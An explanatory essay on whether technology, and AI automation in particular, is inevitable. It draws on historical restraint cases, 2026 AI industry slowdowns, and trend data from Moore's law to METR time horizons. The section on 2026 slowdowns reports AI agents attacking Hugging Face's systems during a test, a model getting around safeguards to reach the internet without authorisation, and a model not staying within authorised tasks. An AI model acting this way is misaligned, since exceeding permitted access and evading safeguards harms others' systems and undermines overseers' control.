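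The fourth step is plausible for many jobs. Someone has to be in the room to use even a better vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Still, knowing that a machine could do a task in principle doesn't tell us when it will do it more cheaply than a person. Customers also sometimes want a person to do the work. For example, people still pay to watch human grandmasters play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

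The third step has the most historical evidence behind it, and it is a narrower claim than the image of the stream suggests. Barnett and colleagues argue only that humanity cannot give up a technology that has no substitute and offers large, immediate benefits. They concede that governments can easily restrict a technology with good substitutes and may be able to delay even one with none.

### How competition could defeat restraint

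In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe described a mechanism that could make this true, which he called military-economic adaptationism. States and companies with more effective technologies become richer or stronger, then conquer their rivals, take their customers or frighten them into copying. Eventually nearly all the survivors use the effective technologies, even those that never wanted to.

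How soon this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that two countries have equally large economies growing at 2 per cent a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3 per cent. After 20 years its economy is larger than the other's by a factor of

(1.03 / 1.02)²⁰ ≈ 1.22

The other country might accept being 18 per cent poorer to avoid a technology it dislikes. But if the technology raised growth to 10 per cent, the country that adopted it would become about 4.5 times as rich as the one that declined it, which might then struggle to defend itself. Barnett and colleagues expect the effect of advanced AI to be closer to this second case.

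Dafoe thought determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Competition has more influence across centuries and whole groups of states, while someone who studies one workshop or one decade will find more room for choice. Competition has this influence only if falling behind is dangerous, the benefits go to whoever adopts the technology, and rivals cannot agree to do without it.

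Japan shows how much the first of these conditions matters. Japanese armies used guns on a huge scale in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country, they restricted gun-making, and for more than two centuries Japan had few wars and made little effort to improve its guns. In 1853, American warships arrived with much better ones, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its army and navy on Western lines. A determinist can point out that restraint ended when competition returned, but by then it had lasted for ten generations.

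### Export bans on machines and encryption

Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery as a failure of restraint. Parliament began restricting the export of textile machines in the 1770s and repealed the last of these laws in 1843. Richard Arkwright had patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to America, where he worked from memory and had similar machines running by the end of 1790.

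The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years but never charged him. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with a warrant decode telephone calls, but hardly anyone bought it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions.

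Although this attempt failed, it left many people outside the United States with worse security for much of the 1990s than they would otherwise have had. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys within the United States. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French computer scientist found one in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken him longer than the age of the universe.

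Both cases are good evidence that it is hard to keep a useful technology to oneself, but poor evidence about whether people can give one up, since Britain kept spinning cotton by machine and the American government kept encrypting its own messages. Both technologies were also easy to copy, because an emigrant could memorize a design and anyone could send a program over the internet. Restraint might last longer for a technology that needs rare materials or very large buildings.

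### Nuclear power and human cloning

Nuclear power needs very large buildings, and some countries have stopped it. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf but has never run it, because 50.5 per cent of voters in a 1978 referendum opposed switching it on. In the United States, utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, partly because reactors cost more than expected and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Stricter regulation after the accident made reactors even harder to build. The United States mostly stopped building new reactors but kept its existing ones, and reactors still supply nearly a fifth of its electricity.

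These cases fit the third step well. Austria had rivers for hydroelectric power, and America had coal and gas. But the substitutes were "about as good" as nuclear power only if one ignores air pollution, which has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. Voters and regulators chose an alternative that was worse in an important respect, and their countries did not collapse.

*Human cloning* has been possible in principle since 1996, when the sheep Dolly was born in Scotland. Thirty years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this apparent counterexample but argue that one generation of restraint proves little, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage.

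Human cloning is probably a weak test of whether bans can stop a technology. A clone of a brilliant physicist would take more than twenty years to grow up and might not become a physicist. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb from 277 attempts, a success rate that would be unacceptable for human babies. Doctors had little to gain from cloning and a lot to lose, and infertile couples could usually have a child in other ways, so the bans may have made little difference.

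Editing the genes of human embryos is a somewhat better test, because parents might pay for healthier children and the editing tools are fairly cheap. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create twin girls with edited genes, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China punished him even though it was competing with America in biotechnology. But the benefit would again take a generation to arrive, and couples can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases.

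### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test of whether a technology can be stopped, because no other weapon could replace them. Humanity failed to prevent them. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later.

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has gone much better. President John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked on the technology and stopped, and South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

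American protection explains much of this, as a determinist can point out, because South Korea had less need for its own bomb when it could rely on an ally's. But the alliance was also a policy that somebody had to choose and maintain. Whether nuclear weapons support the third step therefore depends on whether one asks about their existence or their spread. Competition produced the first bomb quickly, and then diplomacy, threats and treaties helped to keep dozens of capable countries from building one.

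Biological weapons, which Barnett and colleagues don't discuss, are a harder case for their argument. American field trials in the 1960s suggested that airborne germs could kill people over an area as large as a nuclear bomb could, at much lower cost. President Richard Nixon still ended the offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Part of the reasoning was that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weak states more than strong ones, so America, which already had nuclear weapons, would be safer if nobody developed biological ones.

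The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. As the third step would predict, the ban didn't prevent a powerful state from developing the weapons. But the programme gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and the United States went decades without being conquered or forced to restart its own programme.

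### Can any case count against the premise?

In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago objects that the claim is unfalsifiable. A determinist can say that any technology people develop had a decisive advantage, and that any technology they leave alone can't have been very important. He also points out that Barnett and colleagues first say humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, but later defend this only for technologies with overwhelming advantages.

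His objection resembles the problem with Kroeber's theory, in which the only evidence that a society was ready for an idea was that it accepted the idea. It's a little too strong here, because the third step names two conditions that people can check before they know the result. One can ask whether a technology has a substitute and how soon it would pay. The difficulty is that the answers often depend on judgement:

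| Technology | Was there a good substitute? | Was the advantage large and quick? | How far did restraint go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | No | Yes | Failed within about twenty years |
| Encryption | No | Yes | Delayed strong products abroad for some years |
| Nuclear power | Yes, if one ignores pollution | No | Stopped it in some countries |
| Human cloning | For most couples | No | No confirmed case in thirty years |
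| Nuclear weapons | For allies of a nuclear power | Yes | Failed to prevent them, but limited their spread |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear powers | Disputed | Most states abstained and one large state cheated |

The table contains no technology that clearly had no substitute, promised a huge and immediate advantage, and stayed unbuilt for many decades. This supports Barnett and colleagues, but less than it seems to, because we mostly learn how large a technology's advantage is by watching someone use it. Generals in 1935 could not have known what an atomic bomb would do to a city. If people had declined to build an equally powerful device, it would now look like a speculative idea with uncertain benefits, and nobody would list it in the table as a success for restraint.

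Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from developing a technology, because technologies that nobody built leave few reminders. Few people remember Project Pluto, for example, an American plan for a cruise missile powered by an unshielded nuclear reactor. Engineers ran the engine successfully on the ground in 1964, and the government cancelled the project a few weeks later. Ballistic missiles could already do the job, so the cancellation fits the third step. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018, which makes the cancellation look more like a half-century delay than a permanent refusal.

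Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people could have pursued for a large benefit but did not. One example in her *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators effectively stopped human trials from the late 1970s until the mid-2000s because an early vaccine seemed to have harmed some children.

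That is a case of restraint on something valuable, but it doesn't contradict Dafoe's mechanism. Most of the people who would have benefited were poor and lived far from the companies and regulators making the decisions, and no country lost a war or an export market for lack of the vaccine. Grace's examples show that large benefits to humanity don't guarantee development. The third step is about benefits that make one competitor stronger than another, and a technology can often help humanity without doing that.

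Barnett and colleagues could make their claim much easier to test by specifying in advance how large an advantage a technology must offer and how long a restriction on it could last. For example, they might say that no restriction on a technology that experts expect to double a country's growth rate will last more than 20 years. The claim now gives no date for full automation, so someone could still defend it in 2126 even if most people had jobs.

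### Replies that accept part of the argument

Drago's main positive claim is that people can create substitutes by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when neither could compete with coal, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment far more cheaply. Drago exaggerates when he says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity. They produce about a third, though they make up nearly half of generating capacity. But the example still shows a gap in the third step. If good substitutes make restraint easy, and people can deliberately invent them, then people have more control than a list of today's alternatives suggests.

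Drago wants AI developers to do the same with tools that make workers more productive, such as models that are tailored to one person's work and act only for that person. He has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds such models. His proposal also depends on whether a worker with an AI assistant can compete with the AI on its own, which nobody knows yet. Solar panels replaced coal because a unit of electricity is equally useful from either source, but the assisted worker may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the AI.

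Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit people if its goal is inevitable. This is less of a contradiction than he thinks, because a company can believe that a technology is inevitable and still want to build it first. But Mechanize's offer implies that its engineers will make automation arrive sooner, which means the date depends on what people choose to work on.

The date could matter a great deal. Drago quotes an earlier essay in which Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett thinks people could live well on investments and government payments instead, but a country that expected this to happen in 2060 would have much longer to arrange those payments than one that expected it in 2035.

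*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by Keller, accepts a good deal of determinism. Keller thinks that how a society produces things strongly influences its character. For example, growing rice requires families to share water and coordinate their work more than growing wheat does. But Keller uses the image of the stream to argue that determinism has limits, pointing out that a lot of the world's water is not in the sea, and that some of it has been frozen in glaciers for hundreds of thousands of years.

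Keller's better argument is that even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters to the people who live through it. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anyone did, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller also admits that delay can do harm. If self-driving cars would save lives, more people die every year that a union or a regulator holds them back. Anyone who wants to speed up or slow down a technology therefore has to compare the harms, even if the outcome is fixed.

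Barnett and colleagues also leave out events that could change where technology ends up. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. We don't know that his superiors would have launched a counterattack if he had reported the missiles as real, but a nuclear war could have set technology back by generations. A forecast that humanity will eventually automate its work assumes at least that no such catastrophe happens first.

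Smaller differences can last for centuries too. Printers in China were using movable type by the 1040s, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg. It did not become the main way of printing there until the nineteenth century, probably because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters, while Gutenberg needed only a few dozen letters. China and Europe used movable type so differently that we can infer little about its effects from its existence alone, though a determinist can still say that both regions eventually got it.

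### AI companies slow down in 2026

Nine months after Mechanize published its essay, the companies it had in mind began to discuss slowing down. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. That same month, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

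On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposes that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

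Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks and systems its testers had authorised.

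The American government did not want a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Dafoe's mechanism would lead us to expect both reactions from governments that see each other as rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026) add in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to keep improving their products.

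Some critics doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may lose less from a general slowdown than those trying to catch it. Karpf thinks the industry should not regulate itself.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a "particular form of lazy thinking" within the industry (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and Wang objected to treating it as certain and asking only how to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's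 Alexandr Wang*). Yet his first post also declared that superintelligence was arriving, so he seems to have meant that people can still decide what kind they get and how much control they keep. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, but this held back a product rather than the technology.

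Eight days later, Anthropic made the most specific commitment of the year when it postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had caused it, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects would continue and make up for part of the lost time, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

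Nobody at these companies was trying to prevent advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the size of the risks depends on how people build it. He therefore agrees with Mechanize that somebody will build advanced AI, but disagrees about how much the builders' choices matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that this encourages others to race.

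### Six weeks compared with two years

The pauses show that a few executives can change when a particular model begins training or reaches the public. AI's timetable therefore depends partly on people's decisions, at least on a scale of weeks or months. This is consistent with the third step of Mechanize's argument, because Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible.

The pauses are also an easy test because they were short. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for research on safety. If American companies paused for that long while Chinese companies continued at the same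 speed, the American companies would lose their entire lead and perhaps fall behind. The longer delay would need an agreement, or some way of slowing China down too, and nobody had yet managed either for a year or two.

Self-interest could also explain some of the restraint. A model that breaks into other companies' computers, or ignores the limits of its task, is a poor product and a legal risk to its maker. Dafoe's mechanism favours technologies that make their owners stronger, so it gives no reason to rush one that its owner can't control. Grace makes the similar point that nobody gains by speeding up in a race if the winner would die along with the losers, though people may still do so if they underestimate the danger.

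Whether companies would hold back for longer depends partly on what they expect of each other. Suppose that two companies each choose to slow down or race. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 4. Racing is then better whatever the other does, and the third step holds. But suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because an uncontrolled model harms its maker as well. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down gives it 3p on average and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), so slowing down is better when

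3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2

In this second case, companies will race if they consider a race inevitable, but not if they trust each other. Independent evaluators inside each company could help prevent a race by letting rivals check that a promised slowdown was happening. OpenAI's request for common standards, which Business Standard also reports, has the same purpose, since the standards are meant to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. If the first case is closer to the truth, evaluators alone won't be enough, and only a law or treaty that penalises racing could change the result.

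AI is easier to restrain than encryption in one respect. Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find more easily than a program on somebody's disk. But a finished model is a file, which a thief could copy as easily as people once copied PGP. Anthropic said protecting such files was one reason for its delay, and it had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

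The closest precedent for slowing AI is probably a pause in genetic engineering. In 1974, American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating new diseases by accident. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work soon resumed. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. The pause delayed the technology very little and may have changed laboratory practice for decades. But the biologists were mostly academics who could lose a few months without much harm, and their field was not yet a large industry.

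In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, Common Dreams reports. An American law would not bind China, though the American and Chinese governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A ban that both countries could verify and that lasted for decades would test Mechanize's argument much better than any pause so far. To measure the effect of a shorter slowdown, researchers would first have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without it, which requires some confidence that the earlier trend would have continued.

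## What steady trends in technology show

The prices of computer chips and solar panels have each fallen at a fairly constant percentage rate for decades. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly counts the steadiness of such trends, even when people try to shift them, as one of three kinds of evidence for inevitability. Whether a steady trend shows that people's decisions make little difference depends on what keeps it steady.

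### Cost against time and cost against production

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. Economists now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B e^(−at)

Here t is the time in years, a is the rate of improvement and B is the cost at the start. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

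cost = B x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles, whether that takes one year or twenty. Progress therefore depends on how much people build, whereas under Moore's law it depends on how much time passes.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison.

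The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out. Suppose that the cost of a product falls by 10 per cent a year while its cumulative production grows by 25 per cent a year. Cumulative production then doubles about every 3.1 years, and the cost falls by 28 per cent with each doubling, so both laws fit perfectly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

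The predictions differ once production stops growing like this. If annual output in the example stayed level from now on, Moore's law would predict a 65 per cent fall in cost over the next ten years, and Wright's law only 40 per cent. If the factories closed, Wright's law would predict no further fall. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any cases of this kind, because annual production rarely fell much in their data. Costs would therefore have fallen smoothly over time even if progress depended entirely on decisions to build and buy. Governments that subsidised solar power when it was expensive were in effect betting on Wright's law. They couldn't be sure that more production would lower the cost, because the two would also be correlated if people simply bought more of whatever got cheaper.

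### How wrong an extended trend can be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from extending a trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so nothing pulls the cost back to its old line after a shock. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average change over the past m years and extend it. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is

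K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the slope from only m years of data, and it grows with the square of τ because a wrong slope adds to the forecast's error every year.

If K = 0.2, m = 10 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Since e^0.89 is about 2.4, the true cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast. If the forecast for ten years from now is 37 per cent of today's cost, that range runs from about 15 to 90 per cent of today's cost.

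Real errors were larger, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, which raises the factor of 2.4 in the example to about 3.3. They checked the corrected model against more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and it predicted the size of the errors well. It did so without any information about what engineers were doing, which supports the view that overall progress can be predictable even when particular inventions are not.

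Their forecast for solar panels has also held up fairly well. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and extending the trend, a fall of about 10 per cent a year, gives a median forecast of about 15 cents in 2030. They gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, so prices had fallen faster than the median forecast.

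The method works for technologies that improve, so a forecaster has to know in advance which ones will. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States had risen two- or threefold. Nobody could have known in 1960 that it would belong in that group, and for decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

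Trends can also end. According to Kelly, in 1953 the United States Air Force plotted the speed record for aircraft since the Wright brothers. The curve implied that some vehicle would reach orbital speed within four years, and Sputnik did so in 1957. But Sputnik went up on a rocket that the Soviet government had developed to carry nuclear warheads. Once governments had less use for ever-faster aircraft, they stopped paying for them, and the speed record for a crewed jet has stood since 1976.

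### Who kept Moore's law going

The original Moore's law has lasted longer than the speed record, partly because people kept changing what it meant. Mollick (2006) describes it as a series of laws that replaced one another. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to about every two years. Journalists later settled on 18 months. When Mollick measured the density of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found a doubling time of about 26 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives growth of about 1,000 times, compared with about 100 times for doubling every 18 months, 32 times for every two years and 25 times for every 26 months.

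The data changed as well. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only those near the limit of what factories could make, and found none for those years. When Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted the chart in popular articles, he left out this qualification, which made progress look more regular than it had been.

Even so, chips did improve enormously for half a century. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that trends like this persist partly because engineers expect them to. For example, he found that supercomputer designers generally assumed speeds would rise tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 therefore decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several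 processors at once. The expected rate also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association turned the chip industry's expectation into a formal plan. It published roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would require and by when, so suppliers of chemicals and equipment knew what to develop. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted.

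Kelly replies that many of these trends began before anyone knew about them. The density of hard disks had been growing exponentially since 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that the cost was falling exponentially. Expectations can't explain how those trends started, though they may explain why later progress followed them so closely. MacKenzie wouldn't object, since he accepts that many technological prophecies fail and that the material world partly determines which ones can succeed.

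Kelly also asks why belief didn't do as much for solar panels. He thought their price had not been falling exponentially, but Farmer and Lafond's data show that it had. He could still ask why transistors became about 40 per cent cheaper each year and solar panels only about 10, when both industries wanted progress. Physics probably explains much of the difference. A smaller transistor is cheaper and faster and uses less power, while a solar panel has to be large to catch much sunlight.

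Kelly's examples also count against his claim that trends don't waver. IBM improved the density of its disks by about 25 per cent a year until competitors appeared, and then ordered its engineers to reach 60 per cent. Moore recalled that the chip industry once went from a new generation every three years to one every two to get ahead of the competition. Kelly concludes that such a trend is inevitable but its slope isn't. But the slope is most of what a forecaster needs, because density grows 9-fold in ten years at 25 per cent a year and 110-fold at 60 per cent.

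IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* similarly argues that materials limit how fast engineers can learn to shrink circuits, and that consumer demand and individuals' pronouncements also affect the pace.

Competition may have mattered more than the roadmaps. Mollick describes how, around 1980, most American companies were late with a new generation of memory chips because they had tried to introduce too many improvements at once. In earlier years the whole generation would have come out late. This time Japanese companies, which had made modest changes to the previous design, were ready almost two years before most of the Americans and took the market. A determinist can fairly say that the mistakes of particular companies no longer affected the pace. But the Japanese companies had caught up through a joint research programme for which their government paid 40 per cent of the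 cost, and Japan could have chosen not to do that.

Keeping to the trend also took more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. At 2014 productivity, the 1971 research effort would have increased the number by about 2 per cent a year instead of 35. Growth stayed steady because companies kept hiring more researchers. An economist might have predicted this, since chips sold well and rivals were hiring too, but the trend still depended on companies repeatedly deciding to spend more.

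### How long a task an AI can finish

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent.

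In a table that METR published in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, has one of 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, one of 320 minutes. Growth has been roughly exponential, but the estimated rate depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
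|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of 730 days divided by the doubling time. If we start from Claude Opus 4.5 and extend the table's steady trends to November 2027, the slowest rate gives tasks of less than two working weeks, the middle rate about six weeks, and the fastest about nine months.

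It is reasonable to prefer the shortest window because companies began in 2024 to train models to reason at length before answering. If that changed the rate of progress, older models are a poor guide to the new rate. But a slope fitted to only two years of data is uncertain. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when two years of data are used to forecast two years ahead (m = 2, τ = 2), uncertainty about the slope accounts for half the variance of the forecast error.

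By comparison, errors in individual measurements matter little to the forecast. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20 per cent. That is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate.

Later models have done better than the slower trends predicted. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. Four months of growth from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given about 8 hours at the slowest rate and 14 at the fastest. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long.

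Other recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which would mean 64-fold growth in two years. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent time horizon, a stricter measure. Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026), though the company has a commercial interest in how fast its models seem to improve.

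A model with a time horizon of 16 hours also can't necessarily replace someone for two working days, because it fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR mostly uses tasks with clear goals that a computer can score. Office workers spend much of their week finding out what other people want. If METR adds longer and messier tasks, it will measure something slightly different, as Moore did when he moved from the cheapest chips to memory chips and processors.

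### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines results from many tests instead of relying on one set of tasks. It does this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each test is. Once every model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test no longer helps to compare them, but Epoch can replace it with a new one as long as some models have taken both.

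GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The pace has been steady since April 2024, and a later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year.

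However, Epoch chose the scale of its index for convenience, so nobody knows whether ten more points mean a small or a large change in what a model can do at work. The index is good for detecting a change of pace, but we can't use it to predict when a model will be able to do a particular job. METR's measure is better for that, despite its faults.

### The money and computing power behind the AI trends

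Companies have made AI models more capable largely by training them with more computing power, or "compute". In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the most advanced models had grown by four to five times a year since 2010. Some of this growth came from cheaper and faster chips, but more came from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If compute grew by 4.5 times a year, higher spending accounted for more than half of the doublings in compute.

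Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about 410 billion dollars on data centres and other capital investment in 2025. According to a count reported by Tom's Hardware, they planned to spend about 725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 per cent. At that growth rate, they would spend over 7 trillion dollars in 2030, more than a fifth of current American GDP. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, and the trend in capabilities will slow with it unless something else speeds up.

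Better methods could make up some of the difference. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so progress would continue for a while even with a constant budget. But researchers need compute to test new methods, and if ideas get harder to find, as they did with chips, companies will also need more researchers. AI models might do part of that research, which could keep the trend going or make it steeper.

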